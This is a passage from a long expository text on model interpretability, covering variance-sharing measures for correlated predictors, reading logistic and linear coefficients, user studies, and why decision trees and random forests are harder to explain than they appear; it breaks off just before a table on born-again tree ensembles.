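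The best-known method is that of Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, or LMG. It adds the variables to the regression one at a time, records how much R² rises with each, and averages the results over all possible orders. Entered first, age accounts for 19,600 of the 38,800. Entered after income, it accounts for another 2,700. The average is 11,150, or 29%. The corresponding figures for income are 36,100 and 19,200, so its share is 71%. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that this method applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to R².

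John Pratt's measure simply splits each joint term in half. An alternative to LMG named PMVD, for "proportional marginal variance decomposition", averages over the orders too, but with unequal weights that depend on the data. The methods give different answers for the same equation and the same people:

| Method | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Variable on its own | 51% | 93% |
| Variable added last | 7% | 49% |
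| LMG | 29% | 71% |
| Pratt | 22% | 78% |
| PMVD | 12% | 88% |

Only the last three rows each add up to 100%. Pratt's measure and LMG share further advantages, according to *Investigating the 'old boy network' using latent space models* (2021), because neither depends on the units or on the order in which the variables enter the model.

Dominance analysis, which David Budescu proposed in 1993, compares variables in pairs instead. One variable completely dominates another if it adds more to R² whichever of the remaining variables are already in the model. Suppose x₁ explains 30% of the variance on its own and x₂ explains 25%, but once x₃ is in the model, x₁ adds 2% and x₂ adds 10%, because x₁ mostly repeats what x₃ contains. Then neither x₁ nor x₂ completely dominates the other. Researchers who still want a ranking can use general dominance, a weaker criterion that compares the variables'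 overall average contributions to R². These averages are the same as the LMG values. The advantage of dominance analysis is that it also shows whether the ranking depends on which other variables are in the model.

There are several objections to these methods. One is that it is unclear what the shares estimate. *Decomposition of Explained Variation* makes this criticism of LMG and PMVD. R² has a clear meaning, and so does the drop in R² when a variable is left out. An average over all orders has no such meaning unless someone has a reason to treat the orders as equally relevant. (The same source also objects that LMG depends on the order of the variables, but averaging over all orders removes that dependence.)

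LMG can also give a share to variables that the model does not use. Suppose the outcome equals x₁ exactly, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The weight of x₂ is zero, but x₂ could explain 64% of the variance on its own, so LMG gives it 32%. In the sensor example, with signal and noise equally strong, LMG gives the suppressor 25%, while Pratt's measure gives it zero. However, Pratt's measure can produce negative shares. With standardised coefficients of 3 and −1 and a correlation of 0.6, the second variable gets −12.5% of the explained variance. *Decomposition of Explained Variation* defends negative shares by arguing that a variable can reduce the overall variance through its correlation with others, but they are hard to interpret as importance.

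Duplicate variables can also make a ranking misleading. Suppose x₁ explains 50% of the variance and an uncorrelated variable x₃ explains 30%. If someone adds an exact copy of x₁, LMG gives x₁ and its copy 25% each, and x₃ moves to the top of the ranking with the same 30% as before. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) sees the equal shares as an advantage, since the data contain no information about which copy matters. That is a fair defence, but readers of the ranking need to know that it includes the same quantity twice.

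The computation LMG requires also grows quickly with the number of variables, because it needs the R² of every possible subset of them. For 20 variables, that means over a million regressions. Johnson's relative weights avoid this by replacing the variables with uncorrelated versions that stay as close as possible to the originals, then converting the results back to the original variables. *A hybrid econometric-machine learning approach* reports Johnson's warning that these weights are likely to change if several variables are replaced with a combination of them.

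When variables are strongly correlated, reporting a range is more honest than reporting any single share. In the spending example, age accounts for 7% of the explained variance if it enters the model last and 51% if it enters first. Every method that produces a single number leaves out the width of that range, which is useful information.

### Coefficients in log-odds

In logistic regression, coefficients have a further complication, because the weighted sum is not the prediction. It is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability:

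ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding one unit to x₁ adds w₁ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e to the power of w₁. The effect on the probability depends on where it started. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate this with a coefficient of 1.61, or about ln 5, in a model that predicts the risk of a bad outcome. One more unit of the variable multiplies anyone's odds by five. Their example has two people, Alice with a risk of 0.10 and Bob with a risk of 0.25, and the table adds a third person at 0.90:

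| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (Alice) | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.357 | +0.257 |
| 0.25 (Bob) | 0.333 | 1.667 | 0.625 | +0.375 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 45 | 0.978 | +0.078 |

If the model's users treat a risk of 0.5 or more as high, the same change moves Bob, but not Alice, into the high-risk group. It multiplies both people's odds by five, but it multiplies Alice's risk by only 3.6 and Bob's by 2.5.

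For very small changes, the effect on the probability p is about w × p(1 − p) per unit. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Since p depends on all the variables, the effect of each variable on the probability depends on all the others, even though the formula only adds them up. A logistic model is therefore harder to grasp than linear regression, where equal steps in a variable have equal effects everywhere. In a logistic model, this is true only of the effects on the log-odds.

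Dervovic and colleagues propose to restore that property by replacing the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities with a straight line. Their "linearised additive model" keeps the fitted coefficients, divides the weighted sum by about 5.2, adds 0.5, and sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. A coefficient of 1.61 then adds 0.31 to anyone's risk, as long as the result stays within those limits. They add 0.31 to the original risks and get 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. But the linearised model would also change the original risks, to 0.08 and 0.29, so the new risks would be 0.39 and 0.60. Either way, Bob still ends up in the high-risk group and Alice doesn't.

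On public datasets about credit and bankruptcy, linearising made almost no difference to how well the models ranked cases by risk, but it made the probabilities somewhat less accurate. The main drawback is that it turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. On the Lending Club loan data, this happened to around 80% of the predictions from two of the linearised models. A lender who needs to distinguish a 1% risk of default from a 5% risk could not use such a model.

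### Whether people can use the weights they see

User experiments can show whether the gap between reading a coefficient and knowing its effect matters in practice. Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Each of six test scenarios showed an input, the coefficients of a two-variable logistic model and of its linearised version, and both models' outputs. Participants had to say whether a given change in one variable would raise or lower each output, and by how much. The choices for the amount were about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

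Participants did somewhat better on questions about the direction of an effect with the linearised model than with the logistic model (95% confidence interval 3 to 16 percentage points). The advantage was much larger on questions about the size of an effect (23 to 50 points). For the logistic model, "don't know" was the most common answer about size, and only a few answers were correct. The algebra would suggest this, since the sign of a logistic coefficient is enough to determine the direction of an effect, but its magnitude alone is not enough to determine the effect's size. Even so, most participants said that neither model was easier to use.

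The study is weaker evidence about experts than it may seem, because participants did not know what kind of models they were looking at and had to work it out from three training scenarios. Someone who knows that a model is logistic can convert the odds with a calculator, as Alice and Bob did. The results do show that a table of coefficients is not enough without its formula. The sample was also small and came from one company, and the researchers were testing their own invention.

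Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided the problem of log-odds by using ordinary linear regression. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw the coefficients or did not. All participants saw the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

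In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. Those who saw the two-variable model with its coefficients were best at guessing the model's predictions. The coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, are easy to remember and apply. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's prediction before seeing it. Visible coefficients make a model easier to simulate when it has few variables and its prediction is in dollars.

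For ordinary apartments, participants who saw the simple model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than those who used the eight-variable model as a black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first two experiments, people shown all eight coefficients were worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated furthest from them and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

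The researchers also tested whether people would notice a mistake, using a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Since the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients had the information to spot this, but they corrected the prediction less than those who could not see them. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to the US average, had the same result.

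The most likely explanation, based on the other two experiments, is that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the coefficients again did worse, but there was no significant difference among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

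The researchers themselves used the coefficients to invent the apartment with three bathrooms. They saw from the $350,000 weight that the model would overvalue it, and they note that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box. But they knew what they were looking for, while the participants had twelve prices to estimate and no reason to suspect a particular flaw. The participants were also laypeople who worked with one type of model in one market, so the results may not hold for specialists.

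More recent studies also find limited benefits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from an additive model, which adds up the effects of its variables like a linear model but allows each effect to follow a curve. About half the participants saw plots of these curves. Of those who had to choose between the model and their own judgement, 64% chose the model if they had seen the plots and 60% if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes made more difference, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

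People who had seen the plots also made slightly smaller errors, 109 bikes on average compared with 116, but the difference was not statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably, so their study rules out a large benefit but not a small one. They also showed the plots only once, before the task began, which may have been too early to help with individual predictions.

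Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms, approximated each network with a weighted sum and with a small decision tree, and had 340 people predict the network's output. For wine, where the relationships were closer to linear, people who had learned from the weights were right 72% of the time when the explanation was hidden, compared with 64% for those who had learned from the tree. For mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, people who could see the weights were right 66% of the time, compared with 79% for those who could see the tree. Participants who used weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them, which fits the pilot result on apartment prices.

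Participants found it much harder to flip the network's output by changing one variable. For wine, they succeeded in 44% of attempts with weights and 27% with trees. Some failures were due to the explanations, which only approximated the network and were chosen to match it in 90% of the cases shown. But the participants were also a selected group, since another 300 people were excluded after failing a simple comprehension test.

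## What a single decision tree shows about its variables

A decision tree has no coefficients, so people often judge how much each variable matters by where it appears in the tree. The variable at the root seems the most important, and a variable that appears nowhere seems not to matter. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) take this view in passing in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, when they write that a forest is harder to interpret than a single tree, where a variable's influence "directly corresponds to its position".

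### Position in the tree

In the two-condition example, Tree 1 tests A at the root and B below it, and Tree 2 does the reverse. Both trees give the same score for every input, and each variable must therefore have the same influence on the score in both, so a variable's position doesn't measure its influence. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, use the same pair of trees and add that importance scores based on impurity favour the lower variable. This means that two common ways of ranking a tree's variables, by closeness to the root and by impurity-based importance, can give opposite orders.

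Such pairs are common in practice. For four datasets, McTavish and colleagues collected every tree with at most three levels of tests that was nearly as good as the best one, judged by its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf. Some of these trees had trivial splits, where both branches lead to the same prediction. Even without those, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 trees for each different function. The counts are averages over five subsets of each dataset:

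| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Trees without trivial splits | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (whether people accept one) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

A variable's position does show when a person needs its value. Every case goes through the root test, but only some reach the tests below it. In Tree 1, everyone needs a value for A and only half need one for B. If finding out A costs 1 and finding out B costs 10, Tree 1 costs 6 per case on average and Tree 2 costs 10.5. The order also matters if a value is missing. When A is unknown and B fails, Tree 2 still gives a score of 0, but a person following Tree 1 can't get past the root.

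If a greedy algorithm grew the tree, the root variable is also the one that offered the best single cut in the training data. This tells us something about the data, but the choice of variable can be biased. Strobl and colleagues note that CART tends to prefer variables with many categories. There is only one way to divide two categories into two groups, but there are 524,287 ways to divide 20, so a variable with 20 categories has many more chances to fit random noise.

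### Masking and surrogate splits

A variable's absence from a tree is also a poor guide. Suppose 100 patients take two tests for an infection that half of them have. The first test is right about 90 patients, 45 of them infected and 45 not. The second is wrong about the ten patients the first gets wrong and two others, one infected and one not, so it is right about 88.

At the root, a split on the first test reduces the Gini index from 0.50 to 0.18, and a split on the second reduces it to 0.21, so the algorithm chooses the first. Within each branch, the two tests disagree about only one patient. Splitting again on the second test would reduce the index by less than 0.001 and would not change any prediction, so almost any stopping rule would prevent it. The second test therefore doesn't appear in the tree, although by itself it could have predicted the infection almost as well as the first.

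This is called masking. A useful variable stays out of the tree because another variable gives a slightly better split each time. The second test has no influence on this tree's predictions, but it would be wrong to conclude that it contains no information about the infection. In a slightly different sample of patients, the second test might give the better split and mask the first. Suppressor variables cause the opposite mistake in linear models, where a variable can have a large weight without being related to the outcome.

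CART's inventors offered an early remedy, surrogate splits. After CART chooses a cut, it searches the other variables for the cuts that come closest to dividing the cases the same way, and keeps these as substitutes. They are mainly for handling missing values. If a patient has no result for the test used in the original cut, CART can use a substitute cut based on another test.

CART judges a surrogate by comparing it with a rule that sends every case down the more common branch. In the example, that rule would send 50 of the 100 patients the wrong way. The second test disagrees with the first on only two patients, so it avoids 48 of those 50 errors and gets an association score of 0.96. A reader who sees this score next to the root knows that the second test could almost replace the first. In their 1984 book, Breiman and colleagues also counted surrogates in their measure of importance,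 which would give the first test 0.32 and the second 0.29.

Surrogates reveal only variables that sort the cases in a similar way to the variable the tree chose. At the root of Tree 1, B would have been exactly as good a choice as A. But A and B are unrelated, so a split on B sends only half the cases the same way as a split on A, and CART would not list B as a surrogate.

### Parity

Greedy growth can also miss variables that are useful only in combination. Suppose the score is 80 when exactly one of A and B holds, and 0 otherwise. This pattern is called parity, or XOR (short for "exclusive or"). A and B together determine the score, but neither helps predict it alone. Half the cases where A holds have a score of 80, and so do half the cases where it doesn't, so a cut on A leaves the variance in both branches at 1,600, the same as at the root. In the original two-condition example, a cut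 on A reduces the variance from 1,200 to 800. Here, each variable becomes useful only after a split on the other, and the second split then removes all the remaining variance.

An algorithm that looks only one step ahead finds no first split that improves the predictions. If its user requires a minimum improvement for each split, it stops at the root and predicts 40 for everyone. The resulting tree contains no variables, although two variables determine the outcome.

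Without such a rule, noise can decide which variable goes at the root. Suppose there are ten cases of each combination of A and B, and a third variable records a coin toss for each case. A first cut on A or B reduces the variance by exactly zero. A cut on the coin toss reduces it unless heads came up equally often among the 20 cases with a score of 80 and the 20 with a score of 0, which has a probability of about one in eight. The algorithm would therefore put the coin toss at the root, above the two variables that matter, about seven times out of eight.

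Programs that search for the best whole tree, rather than the best next cut, can avoid this problem. Exact parity is also probably rare in real data, because a variable's effects have to cancel out completely. But a greedy algorithm will still tend to underrate a variable that raises the outcome in some cases and lowers it in others.

### Sufficient reasons

For a single prediction, people usually take the path as the explanation: the case reached this leaf because it gave these answers to these tests. A path can contain more than the prediction needs, however. To check this, one needs an exact definition of "enough", and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, provides one. Take a model f, a case with the values v, and a set S of variables. The values of the variables in S are a sufficient reason for the prediction if

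f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on all the variables in S

A sufficient reason is a set of variables whose values fix the prediction, whatever the other variables are. It is minimal if dropping any one of its variables makes it insufficient. For numerical predictions, Marques-Silva also allows a tolerance, so f(x) only has to be close to f(v).

Consider a case in which B holds and A fails. In Tree 2, its path has two tests: B holds, then A fails. But the score is 0 whenever A fails, so the failure of A is a sufficient reason by itself. The same comparison is possible for all four cases:

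| Case | Tests on the path in Tree 1 | Tests on the path in Tree 2 | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | "A fails" or "B fails" |
| Only B holds | 1 | 2 | "A fails" |
| Only A holds | 2 | 1 | "B fails" |
| Both hold | 2 | 2 | "A and B hold" |

The last column is the same for both trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that any two models that compute the same function have the same minimal sufficient reasons. These reasons therefore depend only on the function, while a path also depends on how the tree arranges its tests.

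A redundant test can even mislead readers about the direction of a variable's effect. The 1984 book on CART opens with a small tree for heart-attack patients. It classifies patients as high-risk if their systolic blood pressure is 91 or less, and the others as high-risk if they are older than 62.5 and have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. For a 70-year-old with tachycardia and a blood pressure of 120, the path to "high risk" has three tests: blood pressure above 91, age above 62.5, and tachycardia. The last two are sufficient, because the patient would also be high-risk with a blood pressure of 91 or less. Someone who reads the path might think that a blood pressure above 91 counts towards a high risk, although in this tree it can only lower the predicted risk.

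A reason that lists exact values for numerical variables is narrower than it needs to be, so *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) keeps the ranges from the path. In one example, a published tree for predicting rearrest has a path for people aged 25 or under with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. The first two conditions are enough to determine the prediction, so the reason applies to anyone aged 25 or under with two prior offences, whatever their juvenile record.

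Sufficient reasons also help when data are missing, since a program can make a prediction as soon as the known values are sufficient. McTavish and colleagues tested this on CART trees with three levels by deleting each value with a probability of 50%. Without guessing any missing values, a program that checked for sufficiency could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as one that followed the path and stopped at the first missing value.

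### Why redundant paths are hard to avoid

Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions, every tree has a redundant path. Their example is the OR function, which equals 1 if at least one of m conditions holds and 0 otherwise. Any tree that computes it correctly has a path with m tests for which a single condition is a sufficient reason. The proof is short:

1. Whichever condition the tree tests first, the output is 1 if it holds.
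2. If it fails, the output depends on whether any of the other m − 1 conditions holds. This is again an OR function, so the same argument applies at the next node.
3. The tree therefore reaches the last condition only after the other m − 1 have failed. If the last one holds, the path has m tests, but that condition alone guarantees an output of 1.

With 20 conditions, some case has a path of 20 tests but a sufficient reason containing only one condition. The two-condition example is the smallest version of this, because the score is 0 if either A or B fails. Tree 1 and Tree 2 each have one redundant path, and no other arrangement of the tests could avoid it. Parity is the opposite extreme because every prediction depends on both values. A tree that tests only A and B therefore has no redundant paths, although a greedy algorithm has difficulty finding that tree.

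One might hope that trees designed to be as simple as possible would have little redundancy. Izza and colleagues examine a tree from OSDT, a program that finds the tree with the best balance between accuracy and number of leaves. The tree classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe, and each test asks whether there is an X in a particular square. One of its paths has five tests:

| Square | X in the square? |
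|---|---|
| Centre | no |
| Top left | no |
| Bottom right | yes |
| Bottom left | no |
| Top right | yes |

This path leads to class 1. One can find a minimal reason by checking what keeps the game out of each of the tree's three class 0 leaves. The game differs from the path to the first leaf only in the bottom-right square, from the path to the second only in the top-right square, and from the path to the third in the top-left and top-right squares. A sufficient reason must block all three paths, so it needs the bottom-right square for the first and the top-right square for the second, which also blocks the third. An X in each of these two squares is enough, whatever is in the other three.

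Six of this tree's eight paths contain at least one redundant test. OSDT keeps the number of leaves low, but not every path is a minimal reason for its prediction, because cases predicted for different reasons have to share the tests near the root.

Izza and colleagues analysed 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and found at least one redundant path in each. The share of redundant paths ranged from 11% to 80%. In the heart-attack tree, two of the four paths are redundant.

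They also trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. The first, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels. On average, 32.1% of the paths in these trees were redundant. The figure was 46.9% for ITI, an older program whose trees were deeper on average. The share varied widely between datasets. With Interpretable AI, 86% of the paths were redundant in the tree for a dataset about cars, and none were in the tree for a dataset of handwritten digits.

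The longest paths could be shortened the most. In one ITI tree for thyroid disease, the minimal reasons for a path of 40 tests contained only five or six variables. Part of this difference arises because deep trees often test the same variable several times, so a path of 40 tests may involve fewer than 40 variables.

### Whether redundancy matters

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not consider decision trees interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. A different definition can lead to a different conclusion. Räz, for example, asks whether people can grasp the function as a whole, and a reader can fully grasp a tree with four leaves even if two of its paths have an unnecessary test.

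A redundant path is still correct, since every case that follows it gets the same prediction. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, accepts this but objects that redundant tests direct people's attention to variables the prediction does not need, and can make an explanation too long to keep in mind. Marques-Silva argues that redundancy matters even in small trees, because if it were acceptable, one could just as well give all the variables as the explanation. That argument goes too far, since one unnecessary test out of three does little harm, while dozens can make an explanation useless.

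The path also records tests that a minimal reason leaves out. For example, an auditor can use the path to check whether a lender's tree used an applicant's sex. A minimal reason might not mention sex even if the tree tested it, because the result would have been the same without that test.

Another advantage of the path is that each case has only one, whereas a prediction can have many minimal reasons. When neither A nor B holds, there are two, and they have no variable in common. In one tree that Izza and colleagues trained, a path of ten tests had 39 minimal reasons, each with two to four variables. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev constructed a tree with 1,203 nodes that has at least 2²⁰⁰ minimal reasons for one of its classes, far too many to list. Someone has to choose which reason to show, and a reader who sees only "A fails" may wrongly assume that B does not matter.

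Still, a program can find a minimal reason quickly. It takes the variables on the path one at a time, lets each vary freely, and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different prediction. If it could, the program keeps the variable in the reason; otherwise, it drops it. A single pass is enough, because a variable that the program had to keep cannot become unnecessary after it drops others. The result is not always the shortest possible reason, which is much harder to find. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from an entire Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found one minimal reason in their tree with 1,203 nodes in 1.71 seconds. Since redundancy can be removed this quickly, it is a weak argument against using trees, though a good reason to process paths before showing them to people.

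Another objection is that sufficiency is defined over every combination of values, including some that never occur. Suppose A means "has a fever" and B means "has a temperature above 40 degrees". B can't hold without A, so in practice B alone guarantees a score of 80. But under the definition the minimal reason is "A and B hold", because the function gives a score of 0 to an impossible patient who has a temperature above 40 degrees and no fever.

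Izza and colleagues describe a method that can exclude impossible combinations if the user states them as simple if-then rules. Excluding them can make minimal reasons shorter but never longer, because values that guarantee a prediction for all inputs also guarantee it for the possible ones. Redundant paths therefore remain redundant. Izza and colleagues also report that these paths cover 20.1% of all inputs in the Interpretable AI trees and 37.7% in the ITI trees, but these figures count every combination equally, even impossible ones, so the share of real cases could be quite different.

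The definition gives extremely rare combinations as much weight as common ones, so a reason may have to include a variable only because of an exception that affects one person in a million. A looser definition requires only that the prediction stay the same with a probability of, for example, 99%. The reasons may then be shorter, but they don't guarantee the prediction, and they depend on assumptions about how common each combination is.

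### How well people understand trees

Izza and colleagues assume that people understand short explanations better, but they did not test this with users. A 2016 study by Rok Piltaver and colleagues gives the assumption some support. It found that the most important factor in how easily people understood a classification tree was how deep they had to go to answer a question, rather than the number of leaves or the depth of the whole tree. This fits the idea that long paths are harder to understand, but it does not show that people would do better with minimal reasons.

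Decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes, may be easier to use than trees. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared trees, decision tables and two kinds of rules. People answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and found them easiest to use.

The experiment by Rawshan and colleagues suggests that how much a tree helps also depends on the task. Trees helped participants more than weights did in predicting a network's output for mushrooms, but less in flipping its output for a wine. A path may be little help in flipping an output because it shows how a case reached its leaf, while a person who wants a different prediction has to search the other branches.

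## Why a forest of readable trees is hard to read

A person can read any tree in a random forest like a standalone decision tree, by following a case to its leaf and dropping the redundant tests from the path. But the forest's prediction is an average or a vote over all its trees, so it depends on a separate path through each tree and has no single path of its own.

### What averaging does

Suppose three trees each make a single cut on age, at 30, 34 and 41, and each predicts 0 up to its cut and 60 above it. Their average is 0 up to age 30, 20 between 30 and 34, 40 between 34 and 41, and 60 above 41. No single tree contains this gradual rise, so a reader has to combine all three to find it. That is easy with one variable and one cut per tree, but in a real forest the same variable appears at many depths with many cut points, and the effect of each cut depends on the tests above it.

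A variable's effects in different trees can also cancel out. In a forest of three trees, the first might vote "yes" if A holds, the second if A fails, and the third if B holds. The first two always cast opposite votes, so the third decides every case. A is at the root of two of the three trees but has no influence on the forest's vote. Effects rarely cancel this neatly in real forests, but trees grown from different bootstrap samples can easily differ on the direction of a weak effect.

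Even when several trees agree that a variable matters, it may not change the forest's prediction. If 60 of 100 trees vote "default" and a higher income would change eight of those votes, the forest would still predict "default". Someone who read only those eight trees would conclude that income was decisive.

The size of a typical forest makes it impractical to work through these interactions by hand. According to scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier*, the reference page for the library's forest classifier, the default is 100 trees with no depth limit and no pruning. The number of leaves depends on the data. If each tree has 1,000 leaves, is roughly balanced and uses ten variables, the figures are:

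| | One tree | Forest of 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Tests | 999 | 99,900 |
| Tests needed for one prediction | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Average number of tests per variable | about 100 | about 10,000 |

At one second per test, a person could compute a prediction in about 17 minutes. If that counts as a reasonable time, the forest meets Lipton's standard of simulatability for a single calculation. But the person would have only 100 leaf values and their average, and still wouldn't know which variables had influenced the prediction most.

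### Breiman's grades

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) graded trees and forests like schoolwork:

| | Interpretability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | A+ | B |
| Random forest | F | A+ |

Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability because of the "tangled web" behind a vote of 100 trees. He gave them an A+ for prediction because they ranked first on each of four datasets that the Statlog project had used to compare 18 classification methods. The next best method had an average rank of 7.3. Forests also made fewer errors than ordinary CART trees on all ten datasets where Breiman compared the two. The error rate fell from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast tumours and from 12.4% to 3.4% for letter recognition, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires complex models, which he called the "Occam dilemma", and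 advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

The evidence for the single tree's A+ is an anecdote. Breiman had grown a large tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to a group of judges. One split separated a slow district from the others, and Breiman overheard a judge say that they had known this all along. The judges could clearly read the split, but it only confirmed what at least one of them already believed. Breiman also reports that removing 2–3% of the training data can produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. The grade therefore reflects how easily people can read a tree, and is little guide to how far they should trust what they read.

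### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Computational interpretability replaces such grades with a mathematical standard, based on how much work a computer needs to answer a given question about a model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, by Bassan, Amir, Zehavi and Katz, applies this standard to single models and to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models by voting. One type of model is more interpretable than another, for a particular question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first type than for the second.

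In the table below, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method is fast in every case, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are harder to find than to check.

| Question about one prediction | One tree | One linear classifier | Ensemble of trees or of linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
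| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest number of variables whose change could alter the prediction? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If some values are fixed, what share of inputs keeps the prediction? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |
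| What are the Shapley values? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-hard) |

Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier on every question. The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear classifier because a program can take the most influential values first. Suppose a model predicts "yes" if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 7, where each variable is 0 or 1, and we want to explain its prediction when all four equal 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees a sum of only 5, but fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees 8, so these two values are enough and no single value is. A tree has no such ordering, because how much it helps to fix one variable depends on which others are fixed.

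Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the variables, are instead easier to compute for a decision tree than for a linear classifier. A program can go through a tree's leaves one by one, but for a linear classifier it has to count how many combinations of values reach the threshold. This count is hard only when the weights are long numbers. Bassan and colleagues show that a program can do it quickly when the weights are small whole numbers.

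The last row also applies only to models that output a class. In linear regression the terms add up, so dividing a prediction among the variables is easy. If a forest averages its trees' numerical predictions, its Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values, which a program can also compute quickly.

Voting makes a sufficient reason much harder to check. For one tree, a program only has to check whether all the leaves that are still reachable agree. For a forest, it has to find out whether a single input could send enough trees to the other class to change the vote. It can't pick the worst leaf in each tree separately, because one leaf might require an income above 3,000 and another an income below 2,000. In the worst case, it has to consider combinations of leaves. A computer can easily handle the million combinations from two trees with 1,000 leaves each, but a hundred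 trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

This is why making the trees smaller does not solve the problem. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard even if no tree may exceed a fixed size. A forest of tiny trees can encode a difficult logic puzzle:

1. A tree with four leaves can check one rule of the puzzle, such as "A, B or C holds", and vote "yes" if the rule is satisfied.
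2. Take 100 such trees and add 99 trees that always vote "no".
3. The forest now votes "yes" only if all 100 rules are satisfied.
4. Finding out whether a "no" could become a "yes" therefore means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

Limiting the number of trees helps much more. For any fixed number of trees, every question in the table can be answered quickly except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. A program can still quickly find a minimal reason, meaning one from which nothing can be removed, but it is not necessarily the smallest. The number of trees has to be very small, because ten trees with 1,000 leaves each have 10³⁰ combinations of leaves. Linear classifiers do not benefit in the same way, because most of the questions are hard with only two classifiers and the rest become hard with five.

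Bassan and colleagues advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes explanations easier to compute but could make the forest harder for people to read. A person could easily read ten trees with one test each, but not two trees with 1,000 leaves each, which a program can handle easily.

The results are also limited to the worst case. Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that problems that are hard in theory must be unmanageable in practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, can take exponentially long but hardly ever does, and modern logic solvers handle many large problems that are hard in principle. A computer may therefore be able to explain a particular forest easily. The results don't measure human understanding. By their standard, a tree with a million leaves is interpretable for most questions, because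 a program can process it in a reasonable time.

### Turning a forest into one tree

One way to deal with a hard-to-read forest is to replace it with something simpler. In 1996, Breiman and Shang suggested using a forest to label a new dataset, then growing a single "born-again" tree from that dataset. Their tree only approximates the forest. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer instead look for the smallest tree that gives the same class as the forest for every possible input.

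Such a tree always exists, because the forest's cut points divide the inputs into boxes and the forest's prediction is the same throughout each box. The program tries each possible cut, finds the smallest tree for each side, and stores the results so that it never solves the same region twice. A forest made of copies of Tree 1 and Tree 2 from the two-condition example would shrink to a single tree with three leaves.

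Real forests are less cooperative. Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, using forests of ten trees with at most three levels of tests. These are the averages:

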